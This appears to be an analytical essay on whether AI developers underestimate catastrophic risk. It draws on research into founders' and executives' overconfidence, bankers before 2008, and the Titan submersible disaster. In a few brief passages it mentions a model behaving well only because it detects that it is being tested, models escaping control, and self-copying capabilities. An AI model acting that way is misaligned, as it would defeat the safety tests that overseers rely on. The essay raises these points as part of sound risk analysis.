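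To detect overconfidence, a researcher has to ask how sure people are. Suppose half of 100 founders will succeed, and 20 already know they will fail. Those 20 would put their odds at zero and the other 80 would put theirs at 62.5%, which averages 50%. A higher average would mean that the group as a whole was overconfident. Cooper and colleagues did ask for odds, so Benoît and Dubra's argument can't fully explain the difference between the average odds founders gave their own businesses (81%) and similar ones (59%). The argument is a stronger objection to surveys that only ask people whether they are above average, because 80 of the 100 founders in the example could correctly say that their odds were. If a poll found that four out of five AI companies rated their own safety work as better than the industry's, that alone would not show that they were overconfident.

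Another difficulty is that people often place themselves too low. Cain and colleagues point out that people tend to rate themselves worse than average on difficult tasks. Collins, in *Overconfidence*, gives an example of why. Suppose you expect everyone to score 70% on a test, and you score 90%. The test was probably easier for everyone than you thought, but you may also have done unusually well. So you might raise your guess for the others to 80% and conclude that you beat them. If you scored 50% instead, you might lower your guess to 60% and conclude that you did worse. Nearly everyone who takes the test could reason the same way.

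The psychologists Moore and Healy used this idea in 2008 to explain why the types of overconfidence can move in opposite directions. People who have taken a hard test but not seen their result guess a score closer to their usual one. They therefore overestimate how well they did, while also believing that others did better.

People tend to rank themselves below others at hard tasks. Running a business is hard, yet founders seem to rank themselves above others. One explanation is that they judge a business by the part they can already see. Opening a restaurant, for example, looks easy to someone who cooks well. Cain and colleagues found that too many people entered easy markets in particular.

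The theory predicts that AI developers will make different errors on easy and hard problems. A company might wrongly think itself better than its rivals at a task that most of them manage, such as stopping a chatbot from insulting its users. On the unsolved problem of controlling an AI much more capable than people, it might overestimate its own chances without thinking itself any better than the others. Evidence that founders overrate themselves relative to others therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the hardest safety problems.

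### Long odds and large prizes

Founders might also know that they will probably fail but think the possible payoff is worth the risk. A venture with a 10% chance of earning $5 million and a 90% chance of losing $200,000 is worth $320,000 on average, so someone could take that bet while judging the odds accurately. Koellinger and colleagues cite a study of American incomes in which only the top quarter of business owners earned more than they would have in a job. A person could accept those odds for a chance at reaching the top quarter, or because they like having no boss.

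This explains why people start risky businesses, but not what they say about the risk. Someone who knowingly accepts a small chance of success should say that the chance is small, but a third of the owners in the 1985 survey said they were certain to succeed. Nearly half of the businesses were in retail, where few owners could expect a fortune. The owners may have been repeating the optimistic pitch they gave to banks and employees, but an owner who has given that pitch for a year may well believe it.

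The economist Thomas Åstebro and colleagues studied Canadian inventors who had paid for an expert assessment of their invention. The assessments were good at identifying failures, but about half of the inventors who received the most discouraging verdicts kept working on their inventions. Some may have been gambling on a rare success, because a few inventions earn enormous sums. But persistence was more common among inventors who scored high on a personality test of optimism, which suggests that they gave the bad news too little weight.

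### Experts and their error bars

Overprecision is easier to test than the other types. Researchers ask people for a range they are 80% sure will contain the answer, then count how often it does. Someone who knows little can still do well by giving a wide range.

*Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (2022) cites research in which top American finance chiefs gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the next year's stock market return. The ranges contained it only 33% of the time. The finance chiefs were all predicting the same index, though, so one unusual year could make hundreds of forecasts wrong at once. The paper also cites a study in which physicians were on average 88% confident in diagnoses that were right 20% of the time. Doctors have a reason to err in that direction, since missing a serious illness is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray.

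Engineers and scientists make similar mistakes in their own fields. Magne Jørgensen and colleagues found that when software developers gave a range they were 90% sure would cover the work a project needed, the actual figure fell inside it only about 60% to 70% of the time. Software teams may face pressure to give narrow ranges, because a manager can't plan around a range as wide as one month to two years.

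In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff reviewed historical measurements of physical constants and found that scientists had repeatedly reported error bars that were too narrow, even though nobody pressures physicists to prefer a particular value. In 1941, for example, the recommended value for the speed of light was 299,776 kilometers per second, give or take 4. The true value is 299,792, so the error was four times the stated uncertainty. Physicists could calculate the random scatter in their readings but could not easily allow for unnoticed faults in their instruments.

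Similarly, an AI developer who runs more tests for dangerous behavior will reduce the random error in the results but won't reveal a flaw that all the tests share. For example, a model may behave well in every test only because it detects that it is being tested. Physicists have missed shared flaws of this kind despite their training, peer review and a strong wish to be right.

### Showing founders the record

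Showing entrepreneurs how similar projects turned out can increase their overplacement rather than reduce it. Blaseg and Schwienbacher (2024), in *Biased Calibration Exacerbating Instead of Mitigating Entrepreneurial Overplacement with Reference Values*, observed much of the planning process of 971 entrepreneurs in crowdfunding, where entrepreneurs raise small sums from many members of the public. When these entrepreneurs saw figures for comparable past projects, they used them to set themselves further apart from the comparison group.

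The entrepreneurs may have felt that other people's projects had little to do with theirs, but a founder's own mistakes are harder to dismiss. *Why is Entrepreneurial Overconfidence (So) Persistent?* (Yang, Gaulin and Seegert, 2022) reports a field experiment that followed nearly 1,000 small firms in Utah for about a year. The typical firm was seven years old and had two employees besides the founder. On average, founders in the control group overestimated the next month's revenue growth by 5%, which compounds to 80% over a year (1.05¹² ≈ 1.80). Experience helped little, since the median error was still 4% among firms that were at least seven years old. When asked how far off their past forecasts had been, founders in the control group typically remembered no error.

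Yang and colleagues showed a second group of founders their actual errors every month, but the founders remained as overconfident as before. When they could no longer forget their mistakes, the overconfident founders blamed outside events instead.

A third group of founders received monthly prompts with two parts. The first part was to explain what made their business special and turn the explanation into testable hypotheses. Founders who put more effort into this part became less certain of their forecasts but overestimated their growth more. The second part was to test the hypotheses with evidence, and more effort there reduced the overestimation. Because founders chose how much effort to make, Yang and colleagues used the random assignment to groups to separate the effect of the exercise from differences between founders who made more or less effort. The results are preliminary, although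 they persisted when founders were paid for accurate forecasts. The experiment also took place during the recovery from the Covid pandemic, when revenue was unusually hard to predict.

In an AI company, the equivalent of the failed remedy would be to list past security breaches or missed safety deadlines. A developer could blame each one on a contractor or a rushed launch. The more promising remedy would be to write down in advance what test result would show that a safety method does not work, and then run the test. But even this might make a company more optimistic if it skipped the test and only wrote a persuasive account of why its approach was special.

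### Before and after the launch

Overconfidence isn't always bad for a business. Cooper and colleagues noted that an optimistic owner may work harder and so improve the odds of success. *Nothing Ventured, Nothing Gained* (2022), a meta-analysis of 199 studies of chief executives, disputes the common belief that their overconfidence harms company performance.

*Overconfidence and entrepreneurship* (Kraft, Guenther and colleagues, 2022) combined 62 studies and found that the effects of overconfidence varied by type (overestimation, overplacement or overprecision) and by the stage of the venture. According to Smith School of Business' *The Curse of Overconfidence*, the only clearly harmful effect tended to appear after launch, usually among founders who were too sure of their beliefs. Elspeth Murray, who directs the school's center for business venturing, thinks such founders narrow their attention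 until they mistake important signals for noise. Her example is the founders of BlackBerry, who paid too little attention to Apple.

The result makes sense if optimism helps people begin difficult projects but certainty stops them from changing course. It also depends on which harms researchers count. These studies measured what happened to the venture, but overconfidence that helps a company could still seriously harm people living near its factory.

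Competition does not reliably remove overconfident founders. Yang and colleagues calculated that the median founder in Utah expected another hour of work to add $3 to the firm's value, after subtracting what the founder's time was worth. After correcting for the founder's optimism, they estimated that the hour lost $70. But the firm's accounts leave out the value of the founder's time, and the extra work raises the profits that keep the firm alive, so an overconfident founder can outlast a realistic one.

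### From a failed business to a catastrophe

Business owners' optimism about their own businesses is poor evidence about whether AI developers underestimate the risk of a catastrophe that could kill them. An ordinary business fails when its product doesn't work or doesn't sell, but an AI catastrophe might happen because the product works extremely well. A developer who is too confident about building superintelligence may therefore expect dangerous AI sooner than a realistic colleague would, and may worry about it more. The same developer might also be too confident about keeping it under control. It is unknown which belief has more influence on their estimate of the risk.

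Company size matters too. Yang and colleagues point to a study that found large American firms' forecasts were not too high on average, and to earlier research in which founders were more overconfident than managers of large firms. OpenAI and Anthropic are now very large companies, but founders still lead both. The studies of new owners may describe the decision to start such a company better than its budget forecasts today.

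Overprecision is the most likely of these errors to carry over to AI developers. It appears in finance chiefs, software developers and physicists, including people with no reason to hope for a particular answer. It also matters more for rare events. If outcomes follow a bell curve and a forecaster's 80% ranges contain only 33% of them, the true spread is about three times as wide as the forecaster thinks. Suppose a developer with this fault believes that a model could escape control only if the safety estimates were wrong by at least three standard deviations, and so puts the chance at about 1 in 740. That error is only one true standard deviation, so the actual chance is about 1 in 6.

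A developer that has decided to release a model has usually concluded that the risk is small, so overconfidence mostly leads it to underestimate the danger. For someone who is sure that AI will kill everyone, allowing for more uncertainty would lower their estimate of the risk.

AI developers probably also fail to learn from experience. Founders in Utah could compare a forecast with the result every month, but they were still too optimistic after seven years. Developers get such feedback on costs, schedules and minor accidents, but none on extinction. Because each new model differs from the last, they can also dismiss any warning sign by saying that the old problem no longer applies.

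Overplacement could affect how developers compare themselves with each other, especially on tasks that most of them do well. A company that overrates its own safety work relative to its rivals' has a reason to hurry to stay ahead of them. But we can infer little from overplacement about whether the company underestimates the total risk.

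## Executives who staked their own wealth on their judgment

The head of a large company usually knows more about its risks than any outsider and stands to lose a fortune, though not their life, by misjudging them. If a personal stake makes people judge well, these executives should judge well. Researchers have tested this by looking at what executives did with their own money, which is better evidence of their beliefs than what they told investors.

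### Holding options too long

A stock option gives an executive the right to buy company shares at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. If that price was $50 and the shares now trade at $100, exercising the option brings a profit of $50 a share. Most executive options last ten years, and the executive can exercise all of them after four or five years.

An ordinary investor with such an option would usually wait to exercise it, because the shares might rise further. Executives have more reason to exercise early. They can't sell the options or bet against the company's shares to offset the risk, and their careers may also suffer if the company fails. Once the profit is large enough, a cautious executive should exercise the option, sell the shares and invest the money elsewhere.

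Malmendier and Tate (2004), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, used this reasoning to measure overconfidence among the chief executives of 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. They looked for three signs that an executive was keeping too much wealth in the company. The totals differ because each test covers only executives who could have shown that sign.

| Sign of overconfidence | Executives who showed it |
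|---|---|
| Held an option into its final year | 85 of 661 |
| At least twice kept options past the fifth year despite a gain of more than 67% | 58 of 113 |
| Was a net buyer of company shares in more years than a net seller, over five years | 97 of 158 |

The 67% threshold comes from a model of a fairly risk-averse executive with two-thirds of their wealth in the company. Many executives held their options far beyond any such threshold. For the median option that an executive held into its last year, the shares had risen to about three and a half times the exercise price.

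These signs suggest that the executives overestimate their own ability to make the company more valuable. An executive who was too optimistic about the whole economy could just as well buy other companies' shares. Overprecision would, if anything, lead executives to exercise their options early, because an option is worth less to someone who expects the share price to move little.

### What they did with the company's money

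If late exercisers overrate their companies, that should affect how they run them. In Malmendier and Tate's model, an executive who judges returns correctly invests until the last dollar brings back one dollar. An executive who overestimates returns by 25%, and has enough cash, keeps investing until the last dollar brings back only 80 cents (1 ÷ 1.25), because the executive expects it to bring back a full dollar. But the same executive also thinks the stock market undervalues the company, and so invests less when a project would require selling new shares at what seems an unfairly low price.

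Overconfident executives should therefore invest heavily when the company has cash and much less when it doesn't. Malmendier and Tate found this pattern, and it was strongest in companies that depended on selling shares to raise money. In *Behavioral CEOs* (2015), they found further evidence that overconfidence affects investment, using a test designed to account for companies' access to finance not being random.

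*Who Makes Acquisitions?* (Malmendier and Tate, 2007) found that executives who held options until they expired also bought more companies. They made at least one acquisition in 16% of years, compared with 11% for other executives, and their odds of making one were 65% higher. At Colgate-Palmolive, for example, Keith Crane never held an option until it expired and made no acquisitions in his four years in the sample. His successor, Reuben Mark, held some until they expired and made four acquisitions in eleven years.

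When executives who exercised their stock options late announced a bid for another company, their own company's shares lost an average of 0.90% relative to the market over three days, compared with 0.12% for other executives' bids. The late exercisers had kept their own money in the company, unlike executives who expand their companies at shareholders' expense.

### Other reasons to hold on

Malmendier and Tate found that executives who kept options beyond the 67% threshold gained little or nothing on average by waiting. Keeping the options beat switching to a broad stock index only 46% of the time. If these executives had waited because they knew something good about the company that the market didn't, they should have profited.

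Executives may also have held their options to signal to investors that the company was in good shape. If the signal worked, investors should have welcomed these executives' acquisitions more than those of other executives. The link between late exercise and acquisitions also appeared in deals that executives made after their options had expired, when they no longer had those options to signal with.

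A taste for risk is harder to rule out, and it matters here because a developer may also be gambling knowingly. Someone who enjoys risk might keep options and make bold acquisitions while judging the odds correctly. But Malmendier and Tate found that late exercisers also avoided paying for acquisitions with shares and preferred targets in unrelated industries, and a taste for risk gives no obvious reason to do either. Business journalists were also more likely to describe late exercisers as confident or optimistic.

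Executives may also hold options to delay taxes or because their board forbids them to sell. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) checked the measure against a consulting firm's four-hour interviews with candidates for top jobs. Of the 67 candidates who later ran public companies, nine held options to the end. The interviewers had rated those nine as worse listeners, less open to criticism and lower in general ability, much as psychologists describe overconfident people. But the group is small, and the interviewers never rated overconfidence itself.

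*Behavioral Corporate Finance* (2020), a survey of the field by Guenzel and Malmendier, concludes that selection, learning and market discipline don't keep managers rational. Economists had often assumed that companies wouldn't appoint or keep executives with serious biases. But only about one executive in eight held stock options into the final year before the options expired, so most executives with a large stake in their company did not show this sign of overconfidence.

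The option studies suggest that people with more at stake are not always more careful. An executive who overrates a company will choose to keep more money in it, so a large voluntary stake can be a sign of poor judgment.

### Bank chiefs before the 2008 crash

In 2008 falling house prices and bad mortgages brought much of the American banking system close to collapse. Many people blamed pay schemes that let bankers keep the profits from risky bets while others bore the losses. If they were right, banks whose chief executives had more of their own money at risk should have fared better.

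In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) studied 95 banks that had complete data on their chief executive's pay. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held $35.6 million in the bank's stock and options, about eight times a year's pay, and lost roughly $500,000 for each 1% fall in the share price.

Banks whose chief executives had more to lose did not do better. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that when the dollar amount a chief executive stood to gain or lose was one standard deviation higher, or nearly five times as large, the bank's stock returns between July 2007 and December 2008 were 9.6 percentage points lower. The result held after they controlled for the bank's size and earlier performance. But the percentage of the bank that its chief executive owned had no clear relation to its stock returns, so it is safer to conclude that larger stakes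 didn't help than that they did harm.

The correlation doesn't show that a larger stake makes people reckless, because a chief executive who overrated the bank could have both kept more of its shares and taken more risks with it. Fahlenbrach and Stulz suggest that chief executives with larger stakes were trying harder to serve shareholders, and took risks that looked profitable at the time. Shareholders in a bank with large debts also have an incentive to take some risks, because they keep the profits but can't lose more than their shares.

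If the chief executives had seen the crash coming, they could have sold their shares. In most quarters of 2007 and 2008, they sold only around 2% of the shares they had held at the end of 2006, and new grants roughly made up for the sales. More than 75% of the executives reported no sales. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also found no reported transactions that would have protected them against a fall in the share price. The average chief executive lost $31.5 million on shares and the median $5.1 million, with further losses on options.

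A chief executive who sold shares during the crisis might have faced prosecution for insider trading or started a panic. These worries explain less well why chief executives didn't sell in 2006, when they still held many options they were free to exercise. Companies that required executives to own shares typically set the minimum at three to five times base salary, while the median chief executive held more than 25 times base salary.

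### The money they had already taken out

Several economists replied that bank executives had less to lose than it seemed, because they had been selling shares for years. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann examined the top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that failed in 2008. They concluded that people should take seriously the possibility that pay had encouraged the risk-taking, according to Bhagat and Bolton, who reach a similar view in *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform*.

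Bhagat and Bolton illustrate the problem with a trading strategy that each year has a five-in-six chance of making $500 million and a one-in-six chance of losing $5 billion. On average, the strategy loses about $417 million a year. But if investors think the worst possible loss is only $1 billion, they will expect an average profit of $250 million, and the share price will rise. The chance of avoiding the large loss for three years is 58% (5/6 × 5/6 × 5/6). An executive who knows the truth can sell shares during those years and end up rich even if the bank later fails.

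One study compared what the chief executives of 14 large financial firms received in cash pay and net share sales with what they lost on their remaining shares in 2008. Which amount was larger depends on the year from which the pay and sales are counted.

| Period | Cash pay and net share sales | Loss on shares in 2008 | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2008 | $2,662 million | $2,013 million | +$649 million |
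| 2002–2008 | $2,065 million | $2,013 million | +$52 million |
| 2004–2008 | $1,601 million | $2,013 million | −$412 million |

Bhagat and Bolton prefer the longest period because banks began to expand their subprime mortgage business around 2000. But the totals include salaries and bonuses, much of which a careful banker would also have earned. Without salaries and bonuses, the balance is negative even when counted from 2000, because net share sales came to $1,771 million.

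They also found that from 2000 to 2008, the median chief executive of the 14 firms had net sales equal to 60% of the shares held at the start, compared with 4% at banks that took no government rescue money. This supports their argument, though a chief executive who received large new stock grants every year could sell that much without reducing the original stake.

These executives may have taken out large sums and still failed to foresee the crash. At the end of 2006, James Cayne of Bear Stearns still held $1,062 million in his company's stock and options, and Richard Fuld of Lehman held $911.5 million. Someone who expected the company to collapse within two years would probably not have kept that much. However, the earlier sales may have made both men more willing to run a risk they knew about in general terms, though data on share sales can't establish how much they knew.

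### What mortgage specialists did with their own homes

Bankers' decisions at work reflect their incentives as well as their beliefs. A trader who privately expected a crash might still have bought bad mortgages to earn a bonus, but would probably not have bought a second home just before prices fell. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) therefore used the home purchases of people in the mortgage business to infer what they believed.

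"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" examines managers in securitization, the business of bundling loans into securities that investors can buy. Its sample is 400 mid-level managers who worked with mortgages, many of whom priced or traded these securities, chosen from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference in early 2006. The paper uses public records to trace every home the managers owned between 2000 and 2010. House prices in 20 large metropolitan areas doubled from 2000 to 2006, then fell by more than 30%.

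Cheng and colleagues compared the managers with two groups who had less reason to know about mortgages. The first was 400 equity analysts, who worked for similar financial firms but did not cover homebuilders. The second was 400 lawyers outside real estate law, whom the researchers matched to the managers by age and place of work. The analysts were especially useful because they too received large bonuses during the boom. If the securitization managers had known that a crash was coming, they should have differed from the other groups in four ways:

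1. They should have sold homes or moved to cheaper ones in 2004–2006.
2. They should at least have avoided buying second homes or moving to more expensive ones.
3. Their buying and selling should have earned them better returns.
4. They should have bought cheaper homes relative to their income, because a crash would also threaten their bonuses.

The managers failed all four tests. The contrast in the first two was sharpest in 2005:

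| Transactions per 100 homeowners in 2005 | Securitization managers | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold a home without replacing it | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Bought a second or more expensive home | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |

After adjusting for age and for how many people already owned several homes, Cheng and colleagues found no clear difference between the managers and the analysts in home sales. But the managers made 6.8 more purchases of second or more expensive homes per 100 homeowners than the analysts did, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. They also made more of these purchases than the lawyers, but that gap was smaller and could have been due to chance. The gap with the analysts was larger in Southern California than in New York, even though Southern California had the more extreme housing bubble. However, the Californian comparison included only 52 people.

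For the third test, Cheng and colleagues calculated how each group's housing investments performed from 2000 to 2010. The managers' returns were 4.5 percentage points lower than the analysts', and 2.7 points of that gap came from the managers' trades after 2000. The difference between the managers and the lawyers was again too small to be conclusive. Managers who sold mortgage securities did worse than those who bought them, even though sellers might be expected to know the product's flaws best.

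In the fourth test, the average price of the managers' homes rose from 3.2 to 3.4 times their income during the boom. The analysts' ratio rose from 2.9 to 3.1, so the managers were no more cautious than the analysts. The managers were more likely to sell their boom-time homes in 2007 and 2008, often after losing their jobs. They seem to have expected their high incomes to last.

There is little evidence that the managers saw the danger and passed it on to their lenders. Their typical loan was around 80% of the price, as in the other two groups, and they showed little sign of favoring states where lenders have trouble pursuing borrowers who default.

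Cheng and colleagues list several limits of their evidence. They could not see the managers' other investments, so some managers may have bet against housing elsewhere, though this was difficult to do. The managers were not subprime borrowers, so their own homes are little evidence of how they judged the subprime market. People also buy homes to live in and to impress others. Anyone who had already left the industry because they expected a crash would probably not have been at the conference.

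Experts with good information and their own money at risk did no better than outsiders. It is less certain that they were biased, because even a careful analyst might have missed the bubble. Cheng and colleagues think the most aggressive buying suggests distorted beliefs. They mention shared denial, as modeled by Bénabou, as one possible cause, but they can't test this with their data.

### A stake that nobody can sell

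Bhagat and Bolton's explanation works less well for extinction. A banker can take money out of a bank before it fails and keep it, but a developer has no way to keep the years of life that a catastrophe would take. At most, the developer can enjoy wealth and status before it happens. The evidence that bankers failed to see the danger is therefore more relevant to AI than the evidence that they had protected themselves from it.

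Researchers can't use share sales in the same way to learn what AI developers believe about extinction. A banker who expected a crash had good reason to sell bank shares, but a founder who expects AI to kill everyone gains little by selling shares in an AI company, since the money would soon be useless. Shares matter only if people survive, so a founder who keeps them may be confident of profits in that case but still think extinction likely.

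If nobody could have foreseen the housing crash, the bankers made an honest mistake, and their case is poor evidence of bias. It still weakens the argument that developers will protect themselves, because that argument assumes they see the danger. But the remedy would be different, since training people to be less optimistic doesn't help when there is no evidence of danger.

Executives also had less to lose than AI developers do. A chief executive who lost $5.1 million on shares had often earned large sums in earlier years. The prospect of death might make people examine the evidence more carefully, or, as Bénabou's model implies, it might make the truth harder to face.

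Malmendier and Tate argue that better incentives may not be enough for overconfident executives, because these executives already believe they are acting in shareholders' interests. Malmendier and Tate suggest more active boards and limits on how executives spend the company's cash. Liability for AI companies is also an incentive, so it could be inadequate for a similar reason.

All 95 banks also faced the same fall in house prices, so they are far from 95 independent tests. Economists studied this crisis because it happened, but executives with large stakes may have noticed and prevented other crises, leaving nothing to study. Malmendier and Tate's data cover hundreds of companies over 15 years and largely avoid this problem, but a disappointing acquisition is an ordinary mistake that a company can usually survive.

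## Inventors and operators who staked their own lives

The bankers who misjudged the housing market lost money, but some inventors and engineers have staked their lives on their own judgment, as frontier developers would if AI could kill everyone. In one of the best-documented cases, Stockton Rush died in June 2023 while piloting a submersible his own company had built.

### The Titan submersible

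Rush co-founded OceanGate and was its chief executive and chief pilot. The company charged passengers up to $250,000 to visit the wreck of the *Titanic*, about 3,800 meters down. Its submersible, the Titan, carried five people in a carbon fiber cylinder with walls five inches thick, glued at each end to a titanium ring. Other builders of deep-sea craft used materials with a longer track record, such as titanium.

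On June 18, 2023, the Titan imploded at a depth of 3,346 meters. Rush died instantly, along with the *Titanic* expert Paul-Henri Nargeolet, the British adventurer Hamish Harding, and Shahzada Dawood and his 19-year-old son Suleman. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) gives the fullest account of what went wrong, drawing on company records, sensor data and the testimony of former employees and passengers.

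### Five years of warnings

In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, inspected the first Titan and listed 26 components that needed attention. He argued for more hull tests in a two-hour meeting with Rush, and OceanGate fired him four days later. Lochridge complained to the federal workplace safety agency, which had a backlog and never began its investigation. He withdrew the complaint after OceanGate sued him. He later testified that it was "inevitable something was going to happen," according to Michigan Public's *Coast Guard says Titan submersible deaths were preventable and faults company's CEO*.

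Two months after the firing, more than 20 submersible professionals signed a letter warning that OceanGate's "experimental" approach could end in catastrophe. Rush received a draft and called the organizer to complain.

In April 2019 the owner of another submersible joined Rush on a dive to 3,760 meters and heard noises like gunshots coming from one part of the hull. He wrote to Rush that the noises suggested a flaw that was getting worse under pressure, and later asked what would make Rush stop. In the reply that the U.S. Coast Guard quotes, Rush said he planned up to five more dives to collect data but gave no conditions for stopping.

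The following month a company pilot found a crack about four feet long inside the hull. OceanGate's director of engineering, who had already refused to approve dives to the *Titanic*, said nobody could safely repair the crack. According to a former employee, Rush wanted to grind it out and dive again within three weeks. After a pressure test that autumn, OceanGate limited the hull to 3,000 meters, too shallow to reach the *Titanic*. By then the company had told customers that the 2019 trip was off because a support ship had withdrawn, and had fired the director of engineering.

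So Rush did give way when the damage was visible and a senior engineer stood firm. But he insisted on carbon fiber for the replacement hull too. The new hull made 11 test dives at sea, none deeper than 170 meters, before it took passengers to the *Titanic*.

No government had registered or inspected the Titan, and no classification society, a private body that checks vessels against technical standards, had certified it. Rush said these societies held back innovation. OceanGate called its passengers "mission specialists," which the Coast Guard considered an attempt to avoid the rules for passenger vessels. Rush was left to judge his own work, as AI developers largely are.

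### A bang near the surface

Rush answered doubts about the hull with a monitoring system that used acoustic sensors to pick up the sound of breaking fibers and strain gauges to measure how the hull deformed. His trust in the system had some basis, since an outside specialist wrote in 2018 that it should detect an approaching failure early enough to prevent a disaster. However, an engineer from the University of Washington told investigators that it could help OceanGate decide between dives whether the hull was still sound, but could not predict a collapse during a dive.

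On July 15, 2022, as the Titan neared the surface after its 80th dive (counting those made with the first hull), the people aboard heard a loud bang. Five of the eight sensors were working, and all five recorded it. Rush, who was not aboard, said that the hull had probably shifted in its frame. Employees looked over the outside but did not remove the liner that hid the inside, and the Titan dived to the *Titanic* again four days later.

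The Coast Guard concluded that layers of the carbon fiber had separated. Before the bang, strain on the hull had changed linearly with depth, but on later dives it no longer did so over the first few hundred meters. OceanGate had the data to see this, but plotted strain against time instead of depth, which hid the change. Its new director of engineering, previously a software engineer, noticed that some readings had shifted and told Rush, but neither had the expertise to interpret them.

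Another warning sign took no expertise to recognize. Rush had often said that new noises from a hull that had gone quiet would give ample warning of danger. OceanGate logged no acoustic incidents in 2021 and 120 per sensor in 2022, so by his own standard he should have stopped.

The Titan then spent the winter outdoors in Newfoundland without a cover. On June 12, 2023, a fault in its launch platform left it slamming against the metal deck for about 45 minutes. The Coast Guard found no evidence that anyone inspected the hull before the next dive, which was fatal.

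Thirteen earlier dives in the second hull had reached the *Titanic* safely, which may have seemed reassuring. But even a hull with a 20% risk of imploding on each dive would have had a 5% chance of surviving 13 dives (0.8¹³). Past dives are even less reassuring if each one weakens the hull.

The Coast Guard called the deaths preventable and found that Rush's negligence had contributed to the deaths of the other four. The investigators would have recommended that the Justice Department consider a criminal investigation if he had survived. No court has ruled on his conduct.

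### Why Rush kept diving

A developer might proceed despite a danger because they underestimate it, give it too little weight, are knowingly gambling, or think holding back would change little. The last explanation does not fit Rush. He could have avoided the whole risk by staying on the ship, since no rival would have taken him down in a worse submersible.

Other evidence also suggests that Rush was gambling. OceanGate was short of money, and he made it large personal loans in 2022 and 2023. On a 2021 dive, the Titan could not release the weights it had to drop to surface. The surface team told Rush to drop the whole tray that held them, but he had no spare tray, and losing it would have ended that year's dives. The mission director testified that, according to someone aboard, Rush asked the passengers to wait 24 hours on the seabed instead, saying that otherwise the company would go out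 of business. A passenger also recalled him saying in June 2023 that he would get a dive in "even if it kills me," though this is a common figure of speech and he was frustrated after weeks of failed attempts.

But someone who knows they are gambling with their life should still want easy ways to improve the odds. Rush refused to let his engineers add an audible alarm to the hull monitor. He also once had the front dome fastened with 4 bolts instead of 18 to save time, and the bolts sheared while a ship was hauling the Titan aboard. Plotting the strain data against depth would have taken very little effort. He may have feared that an alarm would frighten customers, but his neglect of easy precautions suggests that he thought the hull was safe.

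The Coast Guard blamed financial pressure and overconfidence in the design. In a separate investigation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2025) criticized OceanGate's analysis of the sensor data. According to the German broadcaster DW, the board found that the company did not know the hull was damaged.

The best explanation is that Rush underestimated the danger, partly because he avoided learning about it. He also misled others, for instance by counting the scrapped hull's 49 dives as part of the Titan's record. This shows he knew some of the evidence looked bad, but people can hide such evidence and still believe they are right. The firings made it easier for him to keep believing he was right. In 2019 the director of engineering had persuaded Rush to run more tests, but by 2023 OceanGate had no one in that job.

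Several of Rush's critics also risked their lives underwater. Lochridge was an experienced submersible pilot, and the man who heard the gunshot noises piloted his own craft. The Coast Guard attributes the industry's strong record to its established safety practices. People who risk their own lives can therefore be very careful, and the personal risk may even encourage care. Rush, the operator who went ahead, saw the least danger, as the winner's curse would predict.

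### Lead, rockets and a hydrogen bomb

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that adding a lead compound to gasoline stopped engines from knocking. By early 1923 lead had made him so ill that he stopped work and went to Florida to recover. In October 1924, after the compound had killed five workers at a refinery in New Jersey, he washed his hands in it in front of reporters and inhaled its vapor for about a minute. He told them he could do this every day without harm.

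On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares count Midgley among scientists who deluded themselves about a danger. That may be right, but he was also selling a product, and he knew from experience that he could recover from a limited exposure. His own risk was much smaller than the one he helped create for the public. Cars spread lead through the world's cities for decades, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in 2021.

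The Austrian rocket pioneer Max Valier had built a rocket car, a rocket train and a rocket plane by 1929. In 1930 one of his experimental engines exploded and killed him. His death is weak evidence of bias, since anyone who worked with rockets in the 1920s presumably knew they were dangerous, and he may have thought the work worth the risk. His apprentice later developed better safety precautions, but after human extinction nobody would be left to do the same.

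The Castle Bravo test is a better example of people misjudging a danger without being reckless. On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it produced 15. The nine-man firing crew was in a bunker about 20 miles away. Radiation kept them inside for hours until helicopters could evacuate them. Fallout also reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died that September.

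Most of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-7, which the designers had assumed would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. Instead, fast neutrons from the blast split it and produced tritium, a powerful fusion fuel. The men in the bunker had every reason to want an accurate prediction, but being afraid could not have helped them see that the physics was wrong. The physicists who made the prediction were mostly elsewhere, some on ships in the area. Their mistake looks more like overprecision than optimism, because they were too sure of an assumption they had not tested.

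### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Physicists in the American atomic bomb project also considered a danger that would have killed them along with everyone else. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air to the same temperature, the reaction could spread around the world.

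To settle the question, the physicists compared the energy that fusion would add to the hot air with the energy that the air would lose as radiation. If the losses were always greater, the reaction would die out. Hans Bethe soon concluded that ignition was extremely unlikely, and Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller found in a later report that losses exceeded gains at every temperature.

The report still ended by calling for more work, because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, finds this alarming because the project went ahead with the first nuclear test in July 1945 despite the remaining doubt. However, the version he cites dates from 1946, so those in charge of the test must have relied on earlier calculations. The 1946 version also covered bombs far larger than the one they exploded.

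Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI reported that the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and released it despite saying that the risks needed further research.

In both cases, people looked into a danger to everyone, judged it unlikely and went ahead without being certain. But the physicists had a well-tested theory and could work out how wrong their figures would have to be for the air to ignite. OpenAI had no comparable theory of what its model could do, so it had to rely on tests, and a model that fails a test might pass with better instructions or tools. Even good physics did not guarantee a right answer, since the same laboratory underestimated the yield of the Castle Bravo bomb test.

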